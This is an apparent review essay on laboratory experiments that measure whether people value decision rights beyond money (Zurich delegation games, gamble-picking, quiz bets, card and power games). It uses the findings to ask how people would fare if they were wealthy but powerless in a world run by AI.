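# Do people value control beyond money? The experimental evidence, and what it predicts about being rich but powerless in a world run by AI

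## What it means to value control for its own sake

People who make their own decisions usually get more of what they want. This explains much of why they like to decide, but researchers disagree about whether it is the only reason. Standard economic models treat a decision right, the authority to make a choice and have it carried out, as a means to some result. Many psychologists and philosophers think people also care about holding that right, whatever the result. Over the past few decades, experimenters have tested this, often with real money, by seeing whether people will pay to keep the right to decide, turn down a profitable but unfair offer, or object to a good result because nobody consulted them.

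The answers bear on a future that some writers on AI take seriously. In it, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the large decisions, and the proceeds make everyone rich by present standards, with good housing, excellent medicine and a great deal of free time. People still choose their own dinners, friends and holidays, but most have no say over how society is run and cannot stop decisions about it that they dislike. Would people accept this bargain if offered it, and would they put up with it if nobody asked them? Experimenters cannot create such a world, so the evidence has to come from smaller cases, and how far it carries over depends on exactly what each case measures.

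### Instrumental and intrinsic value

Suppose a woman manages her own retirement savings of $100,000 and expects to earn 4 per cent a year, and an adviser offers to manage them for her. If she thinks the adviser would earn 3 per cent after fees, keeping the account gains her $1,000 a year, which is enough to explain her choice. This is the instrumental value of control, which comes from getting a better outcome. If she thinks the adviser would earn 5 per cent after fees and she still keeps the account, she gives up $1,000 a year to keep the decision. That amount is her control premium. If she gives it up because she values deciding itself, then control has intrinsic value to her, which would remain even if the outcome were equally good either way.

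The economist Christine Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, treats the total value of a decision right as the sum of its instrumental and intrinsic parts. The woman keeps the account if the sum is above zero. In the second case the instrumental part is minus $1,000, so the intrinsic part must be worth more than $1,000 a year to her.

An onlooker cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both he sees a woman keeping her account. He does not know what she expects of the adviser. Even if he did, she might dislike the risks the adviser takes, dislike not knowing the odds, or care how much the adviser earns. For these reasons, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) argue in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* that counting how many people delegate a decision to someone else cannot reveal an intrinsic value. Their delegation experiment in Zurich avoids this problem by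 separately measuring what each option is worth to the person. Meemann instead finds two gambles between which a participant is indifferent, then asks what that participant would pay to be the one who picks. Because the participant values the gambles equally, picking has no instrumental value, and any payment above zero reflects the value of deciding itself.

The same distinction applies to the AI scenario, which assumes that people stay rich. Someone might reject it because she doubts that the wealth would keep coming once nobody needed her vote or her labour. That may be an excellent reason, but it concerns outcomes, so the value she puts on control is instrumental. Experiments that isolate the intrinsic value of control will therefore understate how much real people would object, by an amount that depends on how much they doubt the wealth would last.

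The distinction between valuing control for its own sake and valuing it for its outcomes might not be a real one, because if deciding feels good, that feeling could count as another outcome. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, accept this for anyone who uses "outcome" to cover everything that people value. They reply that economists in practice mean income and similar things, and that a separate name is useful, much as "transaction costs" was although these were always costs. This seems right, though it leaves the boundary partly a matter of convention. Frey and colleagues acknowledge this for self-employment, where being one's own boss could count as a better outcome or as a better way of reaching decisions.

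### How researchers put a number on it

Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for something. A traveller who would pay up to $2 to choose between two equally good hotel rooms has a willingness to pay of $2 for that choice. Another traveller would rather let the clerk pick, and would choose only if someone paid him at least $1. His willingness to pay is minus $1, and economists call his attitude choice aversion.

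A certainty equivalent is the sure payment that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. In a worked example from *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020), a gamble pays 195 or 75 points with equal chance, and the participant states a certainty equivalent of 140. The average payout is 135, so this imaginary person slightly enjoys the risk. To give participants a reason to state their true value, the experimenters use a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. A computer draws a sure offer at random between 75 and 195. If the offer is at least as high as the stated number, the participant gets the offer. Otherwise she plays the gamble. She can lose by stating a number above or below her true value. If her true value is 140 and she claims 160, she misses an offer of 155 and plays a gamble worth 140 to her. If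 she claims 120, she has to take an offer of 125 instead of playing that gamble.

The method works because participants' choices determine how much real money they receive, which makes this an incentivised experiment. Bartling and colleagues paid 6 Swiss francs for every 100 points, so each of the two mistakes above, at 15 points, would cost 0.90 francs. Average earnings for a session of two to three hours were 75 francs, about $80 at the time. That is enough to make students pay attention, but it is far less than a lifetime of guaranteed wealth, and a person who gives up a few francs for control might not give up a fortune.

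### Five things called control

Researchers use "control" to mean five different things, and a person can have one without the others. An apartment building can illustrate all five.

| Kind of control | What it amounts to | In an apartment building |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | One's own preferences settle one's own affairs | A tenant picks the colour of her kitchen |
| Not being overruled by others | Nobody else's preferences settle them | The landlord cannot repaint it to his taste |
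| Power over others | One's preferences settle other people's affairs | She picks the colour of her neighbour's kitchen |
| A say in collective decisions | A share in a decision that binds a whole group | She votes on repainting the stairwell |
| The power to refuse | Saying no stops the thing from happening | The landlord needs her consent for building work and offers cash for it |

The first three come from work on decisions between two people. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, call them freedom, interference and power, and define them by cause and effect. A person has freedom when the outcome would have been different had her own preferences been different, so someone who picks between two identical tins of paint makes a choice without having freedom. She experiences interference when another person's preferences affect her outcome, and has power when her preferences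 affect someone else's. Ferreira and colleagues use slightly different categories. They call avoiding interference "independence" and the wish to see one's own decision carried out "self-reliance".

In ordinary life, freedom, power and non-interference occur together. Neri and Rommeswinkel imagine a two-person organisation with two decisions to make, each affecting both people. If one person makes both decisions, she has all the freedom and power, and her colleague suffers all the interference. If each makes one decision, both have some freedom and power, and both suffer some interference. Seeing that someone wants to be the boss therefore doesn't show which of the three she values. Chance helps to separate them. If a coin toss decides the colour of the tenant's kitchen, she has lost the freedom to choose, but nobody has interfered with her.

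It is hard to say whether being subject to an AI's decisions would be more like having a coin decide or having a landlord decide. Ferreira and colleagues replaced the other person with a simple computer program that chose its effort at random. They reasoned that a participant facing the program could not be acting from a wish for independence, since no person was there to interfere. But an AI that runs an economy pursues goals, perhaps goals that particular people gave it, and those who live under it may well feel that someone is overruling them.

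A single vote almost never changes the result of a collective decision, a point Meemann traces to the political economist Anthony Downs. If a voter has one chance in a million of deciding an election, and the right result is worth $10,000 to her, her vote has an instrumental value of one cent, less than the trouble of casting it. Yet people vote, and one explanation is that they value taking part. The calculation is different when everyone loses the vote at once, as in the scenario considered here, because rulers then have no reason to please anybody.

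The power to refuse matters most where people cannot walk away. Frey and colleagues suggest that people care more about how others treat them when it is hard to leave, as it is for a party to a lawsuit or a resident dealing with a state monopoly. They cite surveys by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler in which 82 per cent of respondents called it unfair to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, against 63 per cent for a similar rise where buyers had more alternatives. This is weak evidence, because the two stories differed and nobody had to buy a shovel. But if Frey and colleagues are right, being rich but powerless in a world run by AI looks worse, because people can change employers or move to another town but could not easily leave that world.

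In the scenario, people can still make their own choices in private life, but they lose their say in collective decisions and their power to refuse. Evidence that people like to pick their own gambles does not automatically show that they would miss having a vote.

### Why theorists expected an intrinsic value

Several traditions in philosophy, economics and psychology hold that control is worth having for itself. John Stuart Mill, in 1859, counted liberty among the elements of well-being. The economist Amartya Sen argued that being free to choose one's life matters, as well as the life one ends up with, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum held that central human capabilities are valuable in themselves as well as useful for other pursuits. Self-determination theory, which Deci and Ryan (2000) set out in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, holds that people have three inborn psychological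 needs, for autonomy, competence and close ties to others, and do badly if any one of them is unmet. Frey and colleagues brought this idea into economics as procedural utility, the well-being people get from how decisions are made, as distinct from what is decided. Their example is university staff who fully agree with a decision but resent it because nobody consulted them.

These writers have different kinds of control in mind, and they disagree about power. The psychologist David McClelland counted power as a basic human need. Adam Smith, in lectures of the 1760s that Bartling and colleagues cite, thought the love of domination was strong enough to stop slave-owning voters from ever abolishing slavery. Deci and Ryan deny that power is a need, since countless people flourish without it. They use "autonomy" to mean acting in a way that fits one's own sense of self, rather than independence,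 so a person who gladly follows someone else's plan can presumably be autonomous. Their self-determination theory therefore predicts that the rich but powerless will suffer if they feel controlled, but may not if they endorse the arrangement. It does not show that the powerless must be unhappy, though people often cite it as proof of that.

People might also dislike having control, because choosing takes effort and can lead to regret. In a study by Dwenger and colleagues, which Meemann's review covers, some university applicants preferred to leave an important choice to something like a coin toss.

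### Four predictions that can come apart

"Would people accept it?" can mean at least four things: whether they would choose the scenario beforehand, whether they would resist it if someone imposed it, whether they would get used to it, and whether they would live well in it. People might reject the scenario in a survey but hardly protest when it happened. They might also protest for a year, then stop, and still be worse off than before.

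People's choices are a poor guide to how well they will live, because people predictably misjudge their future feelings. Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility*, argue that when people make decisions, they overrate income and status, underrate such things as time with family and friends, and forget that they will adapt. Overrating income would lead people to accept wealth without power too readily. But forgetting about adaptation would lead them to dread powerlessness more than they should, and perhaps also to expect more lasting joy from wealth than they would get. Deci and Ryan regard an unusually strong desire for control as a sign that a person's needs went unmet earlier, so willingness to pay a lot for control may partly reflect those unmet needs.

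Whether people resist losing control is a separate question from whether they value it. Psychologists use "reactance" for the drive to win back a freedom that someone threatens or removes, and "rationalisation" for coming to see an inescapable restriction as acceptable or even good. The same loss may lead to either. Protest also depends on whether people think it could work, so people who don't protest may still object to the loss.

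Deci and Ryan contrast psychological needs with hunger. A hungry person thinks more and more about food, whereas someone who lacks autonomy often stops trying to get it, and may become compliant, defiant or helpless, or take up substitutes. Deci and Ryan hold that adapting in this way damages vitality and health, whether or not the person claims to value the new way of life. This claim is testable only if researchers measure health and vitality independently of the theory, rather than assuming that every contented person without autonomy has been harmed. It would be false if people who had lived without autonomy for years were thriving on those measures. Researchers cannot settle this with a laboratory session of two or three hours.

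## Laboratory experiments that put a price on keeping a decision

Laboratory experiments can test the narrower question of whether people will give up money to keep a decision when keeping it gains them nothing. The simplest approach is to offer people a chance to delegate and see who refuses, as Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening did in *The Lure of Authority* (2013). In their game, a "principal" starts with the authority to make a decision and can pass it to an "agent", another participant. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) reports that principals in this study kept authority more often than was good for their earnings, and that this often cost the agents money too. According to Bartling and colleagues, principals did so even when the two sides' interests were well aligned.

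But refusing to delegate doesn't by itself prove that people value control for its own sake, so Bartling and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier experiment, measure that value in two steps.

### Pricing a decision right in two steps

In the first step, principals play ten games with different payoffs, each about a project that either succeeds or fails. Whoever runs the project chooses between two versions, one that pays the principal more if it succeeds and one that pays the agent more. That person also chooses and pays for an effort level of up to 100, which sets the percentage chance of success.

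The experimenters ask the principal for the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the project. The agent has already entered the effort he would make, but she cannot see it. If his effort is at least as high as her minimum, he runs the project. Otherwise she runs it, with the effort and version she chose for that case.

She does best to name her true minimum, whatever she expects of the agent. Suppose she would accept an effort of 40 from the agent. If she demands 60, she may end up running the project herself when she would have preferred to leave it to an agent who makes an effort of 50. If she demands 20, she may end up with an agent who makes an effort of 25, which is worse for her than running it herself.

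Her minimum therefore identifies two gambles she finds equally attractive. The control gamble comes from running the project herself. The delegation gamble is what she faces if the agent only just meets her minimum and picks the version he prefers. Before confirming, she sees both gambles on her screen and can revise her numbers.

In the second step, the experimenters turn her choices into twenty gambles, two from each game, and shuffle them. She states a certainty equivalent for each, using the Becker, DeGroot and Marschak procedure. Nobody tells her that the gambles come from her own earlier choices. There is no longer a project to run or an agent to hand it to, so she is valuing only the money and the odds.

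The gap between the two prices is the intrinsic value. During the game, the control gamble came with the right to decide and the delegation gamble did not, and she found the two packages equally good. If the right itself was worth nothing to her, the gambles must be equally good without it, and she will give them the same price. If she instead prices the control gamble at 120 points and the delegation gamble at 140, the right to decide must have been worth the missing 20 points:

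price of the control gamble + intrinsic value of deciding = price of the delegation gamble

Her attitude to risk affects both steps alike. So does any concern for the other player's earnings, because the gambles in the second step also pay another participant. Dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, should not matter either. She does not know how hard the agent will work, but she hands over the project only if he meets her minimum, so delegating can be no worse than the gamble she had in mind.

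Game 1 shows how the numbers work. Success pays the principal 220 points under her own version of the project and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays her 100 either way. Effort costs 0.01 times its square, so an effort of 50 costs 25 points. If she runs the project with effort E, she earns on average

100 + 1.2 × E − 0.01 × E²

because each extra percentage point of success is worth 1 per cent of the 120-point difference between success and failure. The total is highest at an effort of 60, where it comes to 100 + 72 − 36 = 136. If an agent runs the project with effort e, she pays no cost and earns 100 + 0.9 × e on average, which reaches 136 when e is 40. A principal who cares only about average earnings should therefore delegate to any agent who offers 40 or more.

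A principal who insisted on an effort of at least 55 would be demanding a gamble worth 100 + 49.5 = 149.5 points on average, 13.5 points (about 10 per cent) more than she earns by keeping control. She would turn down every agent whose effort is between 40 and 54, although each would earn her at least as much as she earns alone. Bartling and colleagues give the optimal efforts of 60 and 40. The case of 55 is not from their paper; it applies the formula to their payoffs.

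### What the principals gave up

The 69 principals in Zurich priced the delegation gambles 16.7 per cent higher than the control gambles on average. Of these principals, 83 per cent put a positive value on deciding and 16 per cent a negative one. The average price gap was positive in all ten games. Herz had found a similar premium of 14.2 per cent in his doctoral thesis, using 36 principals and twelve other games, and 33 of the 36 put a positive value on deciding.

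The gap shrinks to 7.1 per cent if we compare the average payouts of the gambles instead of the prices people put on them. Dislike of risk probably explains much of the difference between the two measures. In game 1, a principal who runs the project at an effort of 60 gets 184 points if it succeeds and 64 if it fails, whereas the delegated project always pays her at least 100. A cautious person values the control gamble less because of that risk, so her stated prices differ by more than the average payouts do. The stated prices are the better measure for her, but they depend on her ability to price gambles sensibly.

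The premium also grew with the stakes. In five of the games the experimenters doubled every payoff and cost, and the value of deciding roughly doubled too, rising by 18.6 points, or about 1.10 Swiss francs. People therefore gave up something closer to a constant share of the stakes than a small fixed amount. But doubling raised the top prize in game 1 only from about 13 francs to 26, which is a narrow range from which to predict what people would do with a fortune.

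Principals valued deciding less when their interests conflicted more with the agent's. The method removes the instrumental value of deciding, so this result doesn't count the greater loss a principal risks by handing the decision to an agent who disagrees with her. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a decision is more pleasant to make when it also helps the other person. I am cautious about this result because it depends on the stated prices. In one of the two games with no conflict, the gap in average payouts was too small to distinguish from zero.

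### Loss aversion, luck and confusion

Principals started each game with the right to decide, so giving it up might have felt like a loss, and most people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. This loss aversion could enlarge the premium but could hardly create it, since losing something worthless should not hurt. To check, the experimenters offered each participant six coin-flip bets, each of which would win 6 francs or lose between 2 and 7. Those who turned down more bets did not show larger premiums. In the AI scenario, loss aversion would be part of the real reaction anyway, because people today would be giving up a say they already have.

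People may also value deciding because they imagine that their own involvement improves their luck, which psychologists call the illusion of control. To test for this, the experimenters let principals pay to roll the dice that settled their own gambles instead of having the experimenter roll them. Of the principals, 91 per cent would not pay anything. Charness and Gneezy, who devised the test, had also found that fewer than 10 per cent would pay to roll. So very few principals would pay just to take part, although they would pay to make a decision.

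Spite could also produce a gap. A principal who keeps the project knows that the agent's offer fell short of her minimum, and she might work less to punish him, which would lower the value of her control gamble. Bartling and colleagues reply that the gap should then be widest where principals set low minimums, since missing a low minimum is more insulting, but they found the opposite. This test is weak because a higher minimum makes the delegation gamble more valuable almost by definition.

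The most serious worry is that participants were confused, because the game is complicated. They had to answer control questions correctly before starting. When payoffs changed between games, principals raised their minimum by an average of 0.74 points for each point that the money-maximising minimum rose. This suggests that they understood which way to move, but it does not prove that each of them found her exact point of indifference.

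### Picking between two gambles worth the same

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a much simpler test. Like Meemann, they first found two gambles that a person rated equally and then asked what she would pay to be the one who picks.

Their participants, recruited online from many countries, begin with ten choices between gamble A and gamble B. In every choice, gamble A has a 75 per cent chance of paying 1,600 points and otherwise pays 600. Gamble B pays either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chance. A computer program changes the larger prize from choice to choice to narrow down the amount at which the participant likes A and B equally. At a prize of 2,100 points, both gambles pay 1,350 on average. B is riskier, so a cautious person needs a larger prize, perhaps 2,400, to like it as much as A.

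The participant then learns that one of these two gambles will determine her pay. In ten further choices, she can either pick the gamble herself or let another participant pick for her. Picking it herself ranges from costing her 600 points to earning her a bonus of 600 points. The other participant earns a fixed amount, so the decision affects only her own earnings. Since she likes the gambles equally, not knowing which one he will pick should not bother her. This design rules out ambiguity aversion as an explanation more convincingly than any of the others.

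Across 1,422 people, the average willingness to pay to choose was 67 points, or 5.0 per cent of the gambles' average value. Of these people, 53.8 per cent would pay to choose, giving up an average of 14 per cent of the gamble's value. Another 19.1 per cent would pay nothing either way. The remaining 27.1 per cent would pay an average of 9 per cent to have someone else choose.

The typical participant cared much less than the average suggests. The median willingness to pay was 12 points, less than 1 per cent of the gamble's value. The sums were also tiny. Ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average premium came to less than seven pence. Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment with university students in Fribourg, at higher stakes of 5 francs per 1,000 points. The average was 43 points, the median was zero, and 45.5 per cent of the students would pay to choose. These figures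 are a little lower than those from the online experiment, though the difference in averages could be due to chance.

Noisy answers are the main threat to this design. Someone who answers the first ten questions carelessly may receive two gambles that she does not like equally, and then it is worth paying to pick the better one. But careful participants showed the premium too. The 49 per cent of people who answered most consistently would pay 5.6 per cent on average, slightly more than the whole group, and Freundt and colleagues estimate that any remaining gain from picking the better gamble was below 1 per cent for them. They also left out 370 people whose answers reached the edge of the range on offer, because they could not tell which gambles those people rated equally.

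As a further check, they looked at 743 participants who kept the choice and made it. Of these, 49.3 per cent chose A and 50.7 per cent chose B. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between careful and careless participants, because an even split could hide strong preferences that cancel out.

In a version with 195 people where a coin toss replaced the other participant, the average premium people would pay to choose was 33 points instead of 67, and 46.7 per cent would still pay to choose. Among the 97 most consistent participants the average was only 15 points, which could easily be zero. So a good part of what people pay for seems to be keeping another person from choosing for them, although the coin also differs from a person in having known odds. Ferreira and colleagues point out that Bartling and colleagues had left open which motive lies behind the premium. The next section covers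 the experiments that separate the motives.

Freundt and colleagues also gave 791 participants four standard psychological questionnaires and a World Values Survey question about how much freedom and control people feel they have over their lives. None of the five predicted the premium to any useful degree. The researchers suggest that the questionnaires measure how much control people believe they have, whereas the experiment measures how much they want. This explanation fits most of the questionnaires but not the Desirability of Control scale, which asks people directly whether they like to make their own decisions and to lead.

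There are at least two other possible reasons. Questionnaire answers often match poorly with choices made for money, whatever the subject. The wish to run one's own life may also have little to do with paying a few pence to pick a gamble. If so, the premium is a poor measure of how much someone would mind losing a say in society.

### Betting on oneself

People often keep a decision because they think they are good at it. They are often wrong, and their overconfidence can look like a taste for control. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured the two separately. Participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly, and they estimated how likely each answer was to be right. If they had cared only about money, those estimates would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent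 of the choices, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

An earlier draft with the same title, by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the experiment in detail. Students at the University of Delaware previewed logic puzzles for 15 seconds each and estimated the chances of a correct answer. They then chose between bets that each paid $20. Because each question was equally likely to appear on either side, people with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. The increase from 50 per cent to about 56 is therefore overconfidence, and only the excess above that counts as a control premium.

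The draft also gives a reason to be careful with the published gap of 8.5 percentage points. Among participants who had stated their estimates and saw them on the screen, 59.9 per cent bet on themselves, against a money-maximising 56.3, a gap of only 3.6 points. The draft's figure of 64.9 per cent is for a separate group of 22 people who never stated any estimates. If the published figure comes from that group, the gap compares the bets of one group with the beliefs of another. Owens and colleagues argue that the higher figure is more natural, because a person who has just typed in her odds may be embarrassed to bet against them. That is plausible, but the group was small.

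Only 26 of the 83 participants who had a chance to pay for control ever did so, and mostly when it was cheap. When the two chances of winning were within 10 percentage points of each other, participants as a whole bet on themselves in 65.8 per cent of choices, whereas maximising their money would have meant doing so in 53.8 per cent. When the chances differed by more than 20 points, they almost always took the better bet.

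Ambiguity aversion could still matter here, because people know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's. Owens and colleagues tested this by giving some participants more information about the partner, such as his score on an earlier quiz. In the best-informed group, the overall gap between actual and money-maximising bets almost disappeared, at 0.4 points. But the average premium per person, calculated from the point at which each participant switched bets, was higher in that group than in the others. They attribute the conflict to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners at a cost. They conclude that ambiguity does not drive the premium, but I don't think a best-informed group of only 26 people is enough to settle it.

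Subtracting overconfidence may also remove part of the control premium. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters Controlling for Control* argues that when experimenters infer confidence from bets, people's wish to bet on themselves inflates the estimate. Owens and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own method. They paid participants either according to their own answer or by a random lottery, and a higher stated chance of success made it more likely that the participant's own answer would count. Someone who enjoys depending on herself would therefore overstate her chances, and the experimenters would mistake part of her control premium for overconfidence.

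Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a much larger premium. In their experiment, 50 people in London repeatedly guessed which of two shapes was the better one. A correct guess won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. No rule connected the shapes to the outcomes, so every guess had a 50 per cent chance of being right. After practising, participants could pay an adviser to guess for them. The adviser was a different computer algorithm each time, and the screen showed its success rate and fee.

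Delegating was the better deal in half the rounds, but participants did it in only 29 per cent. They kept the guess in 47 per cent of the rounds where delegating was better, and delegated in only 5 per cent of the rounds where keeping it was better. In the rounds with gains, a guess of their own was worth £5, but the average participant would delegate only when the adviser's expected payout reached £8.15, a premium of £3.15. Participants were somewhat overconfident, believing on average that they were right 57 per cent of the time, and allowing for this reduced the premium to £2.50. In the rounds with losses, the premium was £3.53 after the same correction, with very large differences between people.

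Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knowingly pay for control, because participants' estimates of how often they delegated correctly were accurate on average. But someone can know that she makes the right call three times in four without knowing that her mistakes nearly all go in one direction. The correction for overconfidence also uses one overall estimate per person, although participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. It therefore misses that anyone with a hunch about a pair would have rated her chances on that round above her average. Keeping the guess also cost little, because the experimenters paid out the average of ten rounds, and participants lost only about 70 pence by their choices.

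### People who would pay not to choose

In every study that counted them, some people had a negative willingness to pay for control, including 16 per cent of the principals in Zurich and 27.1 per cent of Freundt and colleagues' online participants. In the quiz experiment, Owens and colleagues cautiously count 18 people out of 69 who paid to rely on themselves, 6 who paid to rely on their partner, and 45 who did neither. People who value control outnumber those who avoid it by about five to one in Zurich, three to one in the quiz experiment and two to one online, but those who avoid it are still a substantial minority.

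Some of these cases may be mistakes, since a person who does not care either way can appear to have a small negative willingness to pay if she answers carelessly. But 21.8 per cent of the most consistent online participants also had a negative willingness to pay, so carelessness explains only part of the group. In Zurich, principals set the lowest possible minimum in 15.8 per cent of their choices, and the method may have missed some who would have paid extra to hand the project over. Bartling and colleagues ran additional sessions to test for this and found that it almost never happened.

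Some people may also like to leave a choice to chance, and may see giving it to the other participant as a way to do that. In an earlier experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), 29 per cent were willing to pay to have a random device choose for them, close to the share that Freundt and colleagues found.

Freundt and colleagues caution that their experiment measured what each participant wanted once offered the choice. A person who paid to keep a decision might have been just as content, or more so, if another participant had chosen for her without her ever being asked. This matters for the AI scenario because people there may never be asked either.

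### Why the estimates differ

The average premiums range from about 2 per cent to more than 40 per cent. The two figures marked with an asterisk in the table were calculated from the published results.

| Experiment | What the person keeps | Who decides otherwise | Average premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and colleagues | Running a project that also pays someone else | Another participant | 16.7% by stated prices, 7.1% by average payouts |
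| Owens and colleagues | A bet on one's own quiz answer | Another participant, whose answer counts instead | 8 to 15% of expected earnings |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | A guess about shapes | A computer algorithm | About 44%* in rounds with gains |
| Freundt and colleagues | The pick between two equally good gambles | Another participant | 5.0% |
| Freundt and colleagues, second version | The same pick | A coin toss | About 2.4%* |

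The premiums differ partly because the experiments offered different kinds of control. A principal in Zurich who kept the project chose its version, set her own effort and determined what another person earned. A participant in the experiment of Freundt and colleagues only picked between two gambles. The Zurich premium may therefore include the pleasure of carrying out one's own plan, and perhaps of having power over others, neither of which comes from picking a gamble.

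Tasks that seem to involve skill also produce larger premiums, probably because it is hard to remove people's belief in their own ability entirely. Freundt and colleagues similarly attribute their own lower figure to their design, which they think isolates a single motive and better removes ambiguity and any leftover gain from choosing well. I find this convincing for the comparison with the quiz and the shapes. The comparison with Zurich is less clear, because the experimenters there also removed most of those influences and used a different kind of decision.

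Some of the spread comes from how the percentages are calculated. Freundt and colleagues offset people who would pay to choose with those who would pay to avoid choosing, which lowers the average from 14 per cent among the willing to 5 per cent overall. The 44 per cent for the shapes is a premium of £2.50 divided by the value participants placed on a guess, about £5.65. That premium is the price at which they would be equally likely to delegate or not, and is much larger than the amount they actually lost.

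The best available estimate of the value of choosing by itself is 5 per cent, though the median is close to zero. For authority over a small project, 7 to 17 per cent is more reasonable. Both figures measure what people pay for one extra decision when they already make many others every day. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may be like other goods, with each additional bit worth less to someone who already has plenty. If they are right, what a student pays to make one more choice would understate what she would pay to avoid losing most of her choices.

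## Laboratory experiments on which kind of control people want

People may pay to keep a decision for several reasons, and each implies a different forecast about being rich but powerless. Someone who mainly wants to run her own affairs might be content in a world governed by AI, as long as she still chose her home, her friends and her projects. Someone who hates being overruled by others might not be, because decisions she had no part in would still affect her life. Someone who enjoys power over other people would lose nearly all of it. In the Zurich delegation game, a principal who kept the decision satisfied all three wishes at once, and later experimenters tried to separate them.

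### Replacing the other person with a computer

Ferreira and colleagues repeated the Zurich game with students in Rennes, Nice, Osaka and Tsukuba, but varied who would run the project if the principal gave up control. In one treatment it was another participant, as in Zurich. In the second it was a bot that always picked the project version with the higher payoff for itself and set its effort at random. In the third, the bot decided in the same way on behalf of a human participant, who received the agent's pay but made no decisions.

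When a principal keeps the project rather than delegating it to a bot that acts for no one, no other person is involved, so Ferreira and colleagues attribute her premium to self-reliance, the wish to carry out her own decision. When the bot acts for a passive participant, she also affects someone's pay, so a taste for power could raise the premium. She could also be paying for independence from other people's decisions, but only when the agent is a person who makes decisions. Subtracting one version's premium from another's therefore gives an estimate for each motive.

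The table shows the average premium in points, adjusted for differences between participants such as sex and field of study. A hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and 300 yen in Japan.

| Who runs the project if the principal gives it up | Motives that could raise the premium | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | Self-reliance, power, independence | 41.3 | 19.3 |
| A bot acting for a passive participant | Self-reliance, power | 42.4 | 31.4 |
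| A bot alone | Self-reliance | 36.5 | 40.9 |

In France, the estimate is 42.4 − 36.5 = 5.9 points for power and 41.3 − 42.4 = −1.1 for independence, and neither differs reliably from zero. In Japan, both estimates are negative, at −9.5 for power and −12.1 for independence, though the evidence for each is weak. Self-reliance was the only motive that clearly raised the premium in either country. Japanese principals gave up about twice as much to keep the project from a bot as to keep it from a person, whereas a dislike of human interference would have led them to give up more to keep it from a person.

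Ferreira and colleagues analysed 274 principals, with 41 to 58 in each version in each country. A rough calculation from their published standard errors puts how much French principals value power anywhere between −6 and +18 points, so the study could have missed a motive half as strong as self-reliance. The estimate for self-reliance has a different weakness, because it includes everything left over when no other person is involved. If principals set their minimums too high because the game is hard, or misjudge what the gambles are worth, that error appears in all three versions. Subtracting one version from another removes it from the estimates for power and independence, but not from the one for self-reliance. Ferreira and colleagues call the game abstract and demanding. They also ran extra sessions to check whether principals were simply avoiding randomness, and found no sign of it.

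### Paying to keep others out

Neri and Rommeswinkel reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a card game played by 244 students in Cologne. One player bids for the right to pick a card. A card can be green for one player and red for the other, and green pays more. If he wins, he sees his own colours and takes the card that is green for him. If he doesn't, the other player picks according to her own colours, which are unrelated to his, so he has an even chance of green.

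Suppose green pays a player 75 points and red pays 25. He gets 75 if he has the right to pick and 50 on average if he doesn't, so he should bid 25 if he cares only about average earnings. A cautious player should bid more. If he values an even chance of 75 or 25 points the same as a certain 45, the right is worth 30 to him. Neri and Rommeswinkel measured each player's caution separately with choices like this, and counted anything he bid beyond the amount this predicted as the value of control itself. On average, this value was about 20 per cent of the difference between the two payoffs, or 10 points in this example (about 80 cents).

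To separate the motives, Neri and Rommeswinkel varied what the right to pick gave the bidder. In half of the rounds, the other player earned 70 points whichever card the bidder took, so winning gave him no power over her. In another version, the winner's box held a single card that was always green for him. Buying the right then gave him no choice and no power, but it still kept the other player from deciding his payoff. Aversion to interference best explained the behaviour of 56 to 77 per cent of participants, depending on the analysis. There was only weak evidence that people wanted freedom of choice or power.

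Students in France and Japan paid to keep a decision when nobody was there to interfere, while many students in Cologne paid to avoid interference even when they had nothing to decide. These results are compatible, but the evidence conflicts on whether it matters that the alternative decision-maker is a person.

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the timing of the decision may explain the conflict. Their principals had already chosen a project and an effort level, and the wish to see that plan carried out may have crowded out other motives. Bidders in Cologne did not yet know which card they wanted. It may matter more that a principal in the delegation game sets the minimum effort she will accept from whoever takes over, whereas a losing bidder in Cologne has no influence over what the other player does. None of these experiments varied that influence while keeping everything else the same.

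Two further results fall in between. Freundt and colleagues, as the previous section described, found that the average premium halved when a coin replaced the other person. Meemann also compared chance with human decision-makers. She found that people mainly wanted to determine their own outcomes, and that they objected to interference by others only when they stood to lose money. She tested separately for an aversion to paternalism, meaning a dislike of others deciding for one's own good, and it was not a significant motive. Most people probably value making their own decisions whether or not anyone else is involved, and many probably also mind when another person imposes a choice on them, especially one that loses them money.

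### Paying to decide for other people

Neri and Rommeswinkel agree with Ferreira and colleagues that power over others matters little. But in both games, influence over the other player was mixed with chance. In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) gave people direct control over someone else's pay.

In Pikulina and Tergiman's Power Game, player A can accept $12.30 for herself and $12.30 for player B. Or she can give up some of her own money, in most rounds between 25 cents and $2, to set B's pay at any amount from nothing to $16.30. A generous person might pay because she wants B to have $16.30, so a later part of the game offers A the same final payments to both players as a fixed package. Someone who paid $1 to give B $16.30 should pay it again if she did so because she cares about B's earnings, but not if she only wanted to set the amount herself.

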